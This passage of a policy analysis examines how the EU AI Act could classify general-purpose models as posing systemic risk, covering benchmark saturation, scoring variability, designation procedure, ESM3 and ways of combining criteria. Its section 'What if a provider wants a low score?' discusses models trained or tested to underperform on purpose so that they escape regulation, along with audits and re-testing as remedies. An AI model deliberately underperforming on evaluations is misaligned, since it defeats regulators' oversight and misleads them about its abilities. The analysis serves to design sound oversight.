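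- **MMLU-Pro:** The top three scores in Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* lie between 89.5% and 89.8%.
- **MATH and HumanEval:** OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 95.2% and 97.0% in the study's own data.
- **SWE-bench Verified:** OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026.

Flawed tasks and exposure to the test during training, as well as high scores, are reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws, such as automatic checks that rejected correct solutions. Every leading model tested could also reproduce some of the tasks or their solutions from memory, so it had evidently seen them in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but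 later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken too.

The JRC study's definition of saturation is too strict to detect this decline. It requires the three best models to be within one percentage point of a test's ceiling, normally 100%. Neither GPQA nor MMLU-Pro meets that condition, unless the regulator lowers the ceiling to allow for faulty questions.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use a better criterion: whether the leading models can still be told apart. They divide the gap between the first and fifth models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, and call the result R. Their saturation index is:

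S = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. On Vals AI's list, the fifth model is 1.5 percentage points behind the first on GPQA, a difference of three questions. That gives an index of 0.97, which counts as very high saturation. The formula is designed to treat large tests as if they had fewer questions. Counting all 198 questions would give 0.64, which is still moderate saturation.

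Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had high or very high saturation. Tests with more questions tended to be less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, although only four of the tests did so. Secret questions, which Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest as a protection against memorised answers, may therefore do little to prevent saturation.

The finding about test length also counts against the plan to save money by using only 50 SWE-bench tasks. For a model that solves about half the tasks, the standard error of its score is 7 percentage points with 50 tasks and 2 points with 500.

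Their main remedy is an update every six months, advised by experts from several disciplines. Each update would replace saturated tests and revise the thresholds, the list of models and the testing instructions. To keep scores comparable over time, the Commission could use the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks on one scale. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, so the old one can be retired without restarting the scale.

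### The same model can get different scores

Test results depend on how the tester words the questions, how long the model may reason and which tools it can use. On GPQA, GPT-4o scored 43.9% in the JRC study, while two versions of it scored 50.3% and 53.8% at Vals AI. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored higher in the study (53.5%) than at Vals AI (46.0%).

Such differences can change a classification. In the study, Gemini 1.5 Flash scores 1.34 and is safely above GPT-4o. If Vals AI's GPQA results were used and everything else stayed the same, its score would fall to 1.09, while GPT-4o's would rise to 1.20 or 1.32, depending on the version. Gemini 1.5 Flash would then be below the threshold.

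The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is an extreme case. It scored −2.66 and came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. A regulator relying on this result would have exempted one of the strongest models of early 2025.

Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to publish exact instructions and, ideally, ready-made software. For the question-and-answer tests, the model would reason step by step without seeing worked examples, and most results would be the average of three runs. For the software tasks, the model would have a command line, Python and an editing tool. The instructions don't specify a token limit, even though a token limit spoiled DeepSeek-R1's result. They would also need to specify the reasoning mode, because Claude Opus 4.5 scores 79.6% on GPQA in ordinary mode and 85.9% with extended reasoning, according to Vals AI.

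The choice of tools also raises a legal question, because the Act classifies models, while tools belong to the systems built around them. Another JRC study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), points out that the components around a model affect its measured performance, but leaves open how far a regulator should take them into account. Criterion (e) of Annex XIII gives some support for including them, since it mentions the tools a model can use.

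### What if a provider wants a low score?

Developers normally want high test scores, but some might prefer low ones if high scores brought extra duties. They could train a model to do worse on the chosen tests, or run the tests in a way that doesn't show its full ability.

Hobbhahn and colleagues rely partly on reputation to deter companies from seeking low scores, because customers would take a low score as a sign of a weak product. This works only if customers see the same score as the regulator. A company could report a modest result from the official procedure and advertise a better one from its own tests.

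Their other remedies are stronger. Providers would be forbidden to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower their scores, and statistical analysis or whistleblowers could reveal violations. The AI Office could also repeat the tests, and if it got substantially better results with the same method, its results would override the provider's. Since most of the tests are cheap, it could probably afford to do this for every model near the threshold.

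Epoch AI found that the GPQA scores most developers reported were close to the results of its independent runs. But developers had good reason to want high scores at the time, so the finding is weak evidence of how they would behave if a low score saved them money.

### Results come only after training

Developers can estimate training compute months before a model exists, so it would still be needed as an early filter. Tests could confirm or correct the classification once the model was ready.

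A rule based on tests would also need a deadline for testing. The two-week period for notifying the Commission depends on when the provider knows that its model qualifies, so a provider that postponed the tests could argue that it did not yet know. The Commission could prevent this by requiring the tests before release, and again after any update that substantially improves the model.

### What safety benchmarks can add

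A model's general ability does not always indicate how dangerous it is. Vanschoren (2025) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that a model less capable than the leading ones might still help someone carry out a cyberattack, and that general tests would not show this. Vanschoren, who also co-wrote the capability study, wants the Commission to consider safety benchmarks as well. These test for specific dangers, for example by checking whether a model complies with harmful requests.

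Tests for cybersecurity are fairly mature, while those for harmful manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One survey found 144 sets of safety tests. Many are very narrow, and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. A broader benchmark, AILuminate, covers 12 kinds of hazard, and many models fail it more than 10% of the time. No fixed list of questions can anticipate every misuse, so Vanschoren also calls for human testers who try to break the model and for monitoring after release.

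Many safety benchmarks measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, a safeguard that users can sometimes bypass or remove. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. The Commission already holds that safeguards do not exempt a model from the systemic-risk class. By the same reasoning, a poor safety result could support designation, but a good one should not exempt a highly capable model.

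To limit costs, Vanschoren proposes two stages of testing. All general-purpose models would take the general capability tests and some quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model would go on to detailed tests, including those for cyberattacks and weapons, only if it did well on the capability tests, raised concerns in the quick checks or was meant for a sensitive field such as medicine.

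This design could miss the models that safety testing is meant to catch. A model with modest general ability but strong hacking ability might fall below the capability threshold and raise no concerns about manipulation or loss of control. Nobody would then run the cybersecurity tests. Adding a short check for cyber and biological risks to the first stage would make that stage more expensive but would largely fix this problem.

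### A fixed reference model and a moving definition

Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o only as an illustration, and by July 2025 they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. If GPT-4o or o1 were the permanent reference, the class would soon include many models far behind the frontier. On Vals AI's GPQA list of September 2026, 118 of the 138 entries score above the best version of GPT-4o and 87 score above o1, though some models appear more than once.

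The reference therefore has to change as the leading models improve, but companies need a definite score to aim at or stay below. The Commission could meet both needs by fixing the reference for a limited period and then replacing it. It would have to recalculate the reference score each time, because new models and tests change the averages and weights. It would also need access to the reference model, which the provider may have withdrawn by then.

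Choosing the reference is harder. The study says that the threshold should separate the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest of the others. Someone must first decide which models are the most advanced, and the study leaves that decision to the regulator.

The Commission could adopt a simple rule, such as setting the threshold at the score of the tenth-best model or of the best model a year earlier. Using the tenth-best model would keep the class roughly the same size, but a provider could not know its position until competitors had released their models. If the Commission used last year's best model, providers would know the target in advance, but the size of the class would depend on how quickly other companies caught up. Either rule would still need tests that separate strong models from one another. On Vals AI's list, 17 entries score higher than Gemini 3 Pro, which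 Google released in November 2025, but some by less than a percentage point.

Six-monthly updates would also be impractical under a procedure that ordinarily takes about nine months. A delegated act could set the rule for choosing the reference and let the AI Office publish the result. Like an automatic compute formula, this would deprive Parliament and the Council of a veto over each new threshold. The Commission could defend it more easily than the formula, because lawmakers wrote the comparison with the most advanced models into Article 3(64). Replacing the tests would probably still require a new delegated act each time, because it involves more judgement than updating a ranking.

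## How would the criteria work together on real models?

Training compute gives an early warning and tests give better evidence later, so the Commission needs more than one indicator. Annex XIII lists the ones to consider when it designates a model. The annex works well enough as a list of evidence but would work badly as a points system, because a model close to the frontier and a weak but popular one can meet the same number of criteria.

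### How a designation proceeds

The Commission can start a case on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. If it discovers a model with systemic risk that it was not notified about, Article 52(1) also lets it designate that model.

Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or qualifies for the class under Article 51. The alert must set out the facts and reasons and name a contact at the provider. The Commission then informs the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, and can demand documents or test the model. But Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk as a basis for designation. It does not cover an alert that a model has only matched the most advanced models, though the Commission can use the same evidence to act on its own initiative.

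Finding candidates for designation is harder than opening a case. The European Commission does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet the extra duties unless it has designated the model. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger providers had also been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

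The AI Office now has better ways to get information. It sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, and it has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A provider that ignores such a request or gives false information risks a fine under Article 101.

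The seven criteria need not count equally. The Commission's FAQ says that a model's autonomy or tool use, both part of criterion (e), "can be decisive" in a designation.

Article 52 of the AI Act does not mention a hearing, but Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives providers, like everyone else, the right to comment before an authority takes an individual decision against them, to see the file and to receive reasons. Article 94 of the AI Act also extends a product-safety rule to model providers, giving them at least ten working days to respond except in urgent cases. This rule may not cover designations, because Article 94 is among the provisions on supervision. Ten working days would also be a short time to answer a case that the AI Office may have spent months preparing.

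The extra duties begin with the decision. A provider that thinks the decision is wrong has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul it, but must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision.

From six months after designation, the provider can also ask the Commission to reassess the model. Article 52(5) requires "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, so reassessment can address changed circumstances but not a mistake in the original decision. If the Commission designated a model in January 2027 for matching the leading models, the provider could argue in July that those models had since moved far ahead. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reopen the case, and the Act sets no deadline for its answer. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months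 before asking again.

Under Article 52(5), only providers of designated models can request reassessment. The provider of a model that entered the class because of its compute has no equivalent right, even if the model is just as outdated. The Commission has softened this a little, as it may consider information that a provider submits after notification, and its decision on the provider's arguments may set conditions for a future reassessment.

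Article 52(6) requires a public, up-to-date list of all systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the AI Office's contacts with providers but names no model. The Commission's FAQ on its guidelines names none either, so neither page shows whether the Commission has designated one. ChatGPT's designation in August 2026 came under the DSA and concerned a search service.

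Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, so the AI Office must at least have a working list of such models. But the Commission has been reluctant to discuss individual models. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, it declined to say which model versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

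### ESM3 and the modality criterion

Criterion (d) concerns modality, the kinds of data that a model takes in and produces. Many small models now handle text, images and speech, as the leading ones do, so the number of modalities is a poor measure of ability. The criterion is more useful for choosing a fair comparison. A protein model cannot be tested on general knowledge, however well it handles proteins. The annex allows for this by referring to a separate state of the art for each modality, and it specifically mentions biological sequences.

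ESM3, which the American start-up EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, is the best-documented test case for this criterion. A user enters what is known about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function, and the model fills in the rest. This lets researchers design new proteins on a computer before making them in a laboratory.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the extra duties should apply to ESM3 but conclude that they probably do not at present. They are concerned about biological weapons. They divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that their breakdown treats obtaining materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding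 detection as a single step. Other researchers they cite think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

The first legal obstacle is the definition of a general-purpose model, because the Act does not specify whether a wide range of tasks within one field is enough. Qureshi and colleagues point out that ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fit a given structure, label proteins by function and improve designs step by step. Other software can build on its results. Even the smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, more than the one billion mentioned in Recital 98.

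The Commission's guidelines suggest that it is not, since their indicative test is based on language, image or video output. They also treat models trained for chess, weather or physical systems as too narrow, and even a model that generates speech does not qualify if it can produce only song lyrics. A model that does not produce human language is even less likely to qualify.

ESM3's training compute also causes a problem. Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on the smallest version because anyone can download it. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the 10^23 in the guidelines. But they also say that it trained on 771 billion tokens, and one pass over that data takes far less:

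6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The small model would have needed about 165 passes to reach 1.07 × 10^24. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would have needed about 2.4, so 1.07 × 10^24 is almost certainly the figure for that version.

This weakens the argument for the version that matters most, the one people can run without supervision. Its training compute is probably well below 10^23 FLOP. The version above 10^23 FLOP is available only through EvolutionaryScale's servers, with safety filters. The filters would not exempt it from the class, but they make it less worrying.

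If ESM3 counted as general-purpose, the Commission could consider designating it. Qureshi and colleagues rely mainly on criterion (d), because ESM3 handles biological sequences, and on peer-reviewed work that presents it as a leading model for protein design. That work describes a model from 2024, so the Commission would need newer tests.

The comparison with the most advanced models is a bigger problem. ESM3 may be better than a chatbot at designing proteins, but if leading a single field were enough, many specialised tools would qualify, including chess programs. Qureshi and colleagues answer that ESM3's field is unusually dangerous, and Recital 110 does mention lower barriers to developing weapons. This is a good reason to regulate biological models, but it is less convincing as a reading of Article 3(65), which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose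 models.

The Act also exempts models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research. EvolutionaryScale offers the small version free for academic research, so it could try to claim this exemption, although it licenses some versions commercially.

Amending Annex XIII would not solve the problem, because the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to read "generality" more broadly, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines. That would be quick, but a court might reject the broader reading. A safer option they list is for lawmakers to let the Commission designate models that are not general-purpose. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls on goods with civilian and military uses, though this would not address misuse within the EU.

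### Four models, seven criteria

The next table applies all seven criteria to four models. ESM3 is real, and its column describes the 98-billion-parameter version. The other three are hypothetical. The cut-offs are illustrative, except for the existing figures for compute and business users.

| Criterion and cut-off | Frontier model (hypothetical) | Mixture-of-experts model (hypothetical) | ESM3 98B | Small assistant (hypothetical) |
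|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 500 billion total parameters | 10 trillion, 3 trillion active: **met** | 1.2 trillion, 60 billion active: **met** | 98 billion: not met | 4 billion: not met |
| (b) 10 trillion training tokens | 60 trillion: **met** | 25 trillion: **met** | 771 billion distinct tokens: not met | 20 trillion: **met** |
| (c) 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^27: **met** | 9.0 × 10^24: not met | 1.07 × 10^24: not met | 4.8 × 10^23: not met |
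| (d) Images, audio or biological sequences | Text, images, audio: **met** | Text only: not met | Proteins: **met** | Text only: not met |
| (e) Capability score at the reference level | Well above: **met** | Slightly above: **met** | Cannot take the tests: not met | Far below: not met |
| (f) 10,000 business users in the EU | 200,000: **met** | 3,000: not met | No figure: not met | 15,000: **met** |
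| (g) 20 million end-users in the EU | 60 million: **met** | 2 million: not met | No figure: not met | 30 million: **met** |
| **Criteria met** | **7** | **3** | **1** | **3** |

The frontier model doesn't need a designation, because its compute already triggers the presumption. The other results are less straightforward.

The mixture-of-experts model has the strongest case for designation. It matches leading models in tests, and its training compute is only a tenth below the threshold. Its low user numbers make designation less urgent but do not make the model less capable. Like DeepSeek-V3, it uses only some of its parameters for each token, which explains how such a large model can be trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

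This model might also enter the class without a designation. Later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model, so the compute for updates counts towards the total. Two updates of 6 × 10^23 FLOP each would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider would then have to notify the Commission, even if the second update added little ability.

The small assistant also meets three criteria, but for different reasons. Its long training run shows only that the developer wanted a small model to be as good as possible, and the other two criteria it meets measure popularity. Whether the Commission could designate it depends on the outcome of the dispute over reach.

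ESM3 meets one criterion, but the table probably understates the possible danger. A specialised model meets few criteria on a list designed mainly for language models. The Commission would need tests for biological risks to reach a sensible decision.

### Which indicators complement each other?

The indicators have different weaknesses, as the next table shows.

| Indicator | When the provider knows it | Who can check it | How a provider could game it | How fast a threshold ages | Main errors |
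|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | AI Office from records; outsiders only approximately | Distil a larger model | Very fast, as the largest runs grow about fivefold a year | Misses efficient models, includes outdated ones |
| Parameters | At the design stage | Anyone, if the weights are public; otherwise the AI Office | Train a smaller model on more data | Fast, as small models improve | Misses strong small models, includes weak large ones |
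| Data size | Before training | AI Office on request; the public sees broad bands | Change the tokeniser or filter more strictly | Unclear, as new text runs short | Cannot separate small and large models trained on the same data |
| Modality | At the design stage | Anyone with access to the model | Switch off an input or output type | Slowly | Includes many ordinary models |
| Capability tests | After training | AI Office, by repeating them | Train the model to do worse | Within a year or two | Misses specialised dangers, uncertain near the pass mark |
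| Users | After release | AI Office, with data from providers and hosts | Divide users among several models | Slowly | Includes weak popular models, misses capable ones with few users |

Combining two indicators helps most when they fail in different cases. Distillation, for example, reduces both a model's parameter count and its counted compute, so adding a parameter threshold to the compute threshold gives little extra protection. Compute combines well with tests, because a distilled model still has to answer the test questions, and a provider that made it score badly would risk contradicting its own advertising.

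A provider has a strong reason to tell the Commission and supply evidence if its model is wrongly classified as having systemic risk, but it saves money by keeping quiet if the model is wrongly left out. The Commission should therefore rely more on its own searches for missed models than on providers to report them.

### Rules for combining them

If meeting any one criterion were enough, all four models would be in the class, provided that ESM3 counted as general-purpose. SmolLM3 would also be in the class, despite being very small, because its training data is so large. This rule would miss few dangerous models but would give the AI Office far too many ordinary ones to supervise.

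Requiring all seven criteria would have the opposite effect. Only the frontier model would qualify, and not until it had enough users. It would have none on the day of its release, so the duty to assess its risks would start too late. A developer could also keep a powerful model out of the class by offering it only to a few large customers.

A score could be a workable compromise if the criteria had different weights. With equal weights, the mixture-of-experts model and the small assistant both get three points out of seven, so no pass mark can separate them. The Commission could instead give four points for test results, three for compute and one for each of the other criteria. The frontier model would then have 12 points, the mixture-of-experts model 6, the assistant 3 and ESM3 1. A pass mark of 6 would sensibly include the first two models and exclude the others.

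But the result depends heavily on the weights. If the Commission also gave three points each for business users and end-users, the assistant would rise to 7 points and overtake the mixture-of-experts model, which would stay at 6. Choosing the right weights requires a judgment about how much popularity should matter compared with ability, which cannot be made from the data alone. A score would also count some properties twice, since parameters and data largely determine compute.

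The fourth option is to use compute as a filter and then examine the models that pass it. The Act already works partly this way, but models above 10^25 FLOP enter the class before anyone examines them. The AI Office could add a lower filter for its own work and test general-purpose models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. This range would include the mixture-of-experts model and leave out the small assistant. ESM3 98B would be just inside the range if it counted as general-purpose, and the AI Office would then use biological tests instead of general ones, based on criterion (d).

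This looks feasible. At Hobbhahn and colleagues' limits of $1,000 and three days' work per test, six tests on each of 100 models would cost up to $600,000 and take up to 1,800 working days, about a year's work for eight people. The AI Office's safety unit has more than 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*, so the tests would occupy up to a fifth of the unit. Stopping early with weak models would reduce the work considerably.

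A filter at 10^24 FLOP would still miss the downloadable version of ESM3 and other small models with dangerous skills. The AI Office would have to rely on alerts, complaints and reported incidents to find those. It could not oblige providers to notify it when a model reaches 10^24 FLOP, but it could request documents and could test publicly available models.

### How much should a provider be able to predict?

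Fixed rules are easier to plan for. The developer of the mixture-of-experts model can calculate in advance that training will use 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but cannot know whether the Commission will later designate the model. Designation matters a great deal because the developer has either all of the extra duties for a model or none of them, even if the model is close to the boundary. Carey contrasts this all-or-nothing classification with the several levels of risk the Act uses for AI systems.

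Developers most need predictability before training, when they commit chips and budget. Flexibility matters more once the model exists, because tests can show something unexpected. This favours using a fixed compute figure for the early decision and judging exceptions individually. The Commission could make its judgement easier to predict by publishing which models it intends to test, which results would normally lead to a designation, and its main reasons for each decision.

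If the AI Office published these criteria, some developers might keep their models just below the thresholds, for example by stopping at 9 × 10^23 FLOP if the Office tested models above 10^24. This risk seems tolerable, because they would usually have to accept a weaker model. Publishing the test questions would be worse, because developers could train their models on them.

### Should the rules apply to developers instead?

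Another proposal, from Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), is to apply rules to the largest AI developers, identified for example by their annual spending on AI research. They argue that many risks come from how a company works, including how well it protects its research and how it uses new models internally, rather than from one finished product.

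A developer-based threshold has several advantages. Accountants already audit revenue and research spending, and a company stays in the class when it replaces a model. The threshold would also cover models that a company does not release. According to the European Commission, the AI Act covers internal use at least where that use is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. A model used only to speed up a laboratory's own research might fall outside the Act.

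The main objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model. A threshold of €500 million in annual revenue would miss a start-up that had trained the mixture-of-experts model efficiently, and probably EvolutionaryScale as well. It would cover a large phone maker that had built the small assistant, even if the company had no advanced models. Research spending would be a better measure than revenue, because a well-funded laboratory may spend billions before it sells anything. But companies can classify expenses in different ways or divide them among subsidiaries, so the law would have to count whole corporate groups.

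Supporters can reply that most small developers do not build frontier models, and that a separate rule could cover the exceptions. California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. It uses a compute threshold to decide which developers it covers, but applies its most demanding duties only if a developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. This spares small companies those duties but still leaves out a small developer with an unusually efficient model.

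The Commission could not introduce a class based on the developer by delegated act, because Article 51 classifies models rather than developers. It could use a company's size to decide which models to examine first, but it would still have to justify each designation by the model's own capabilities or impact.
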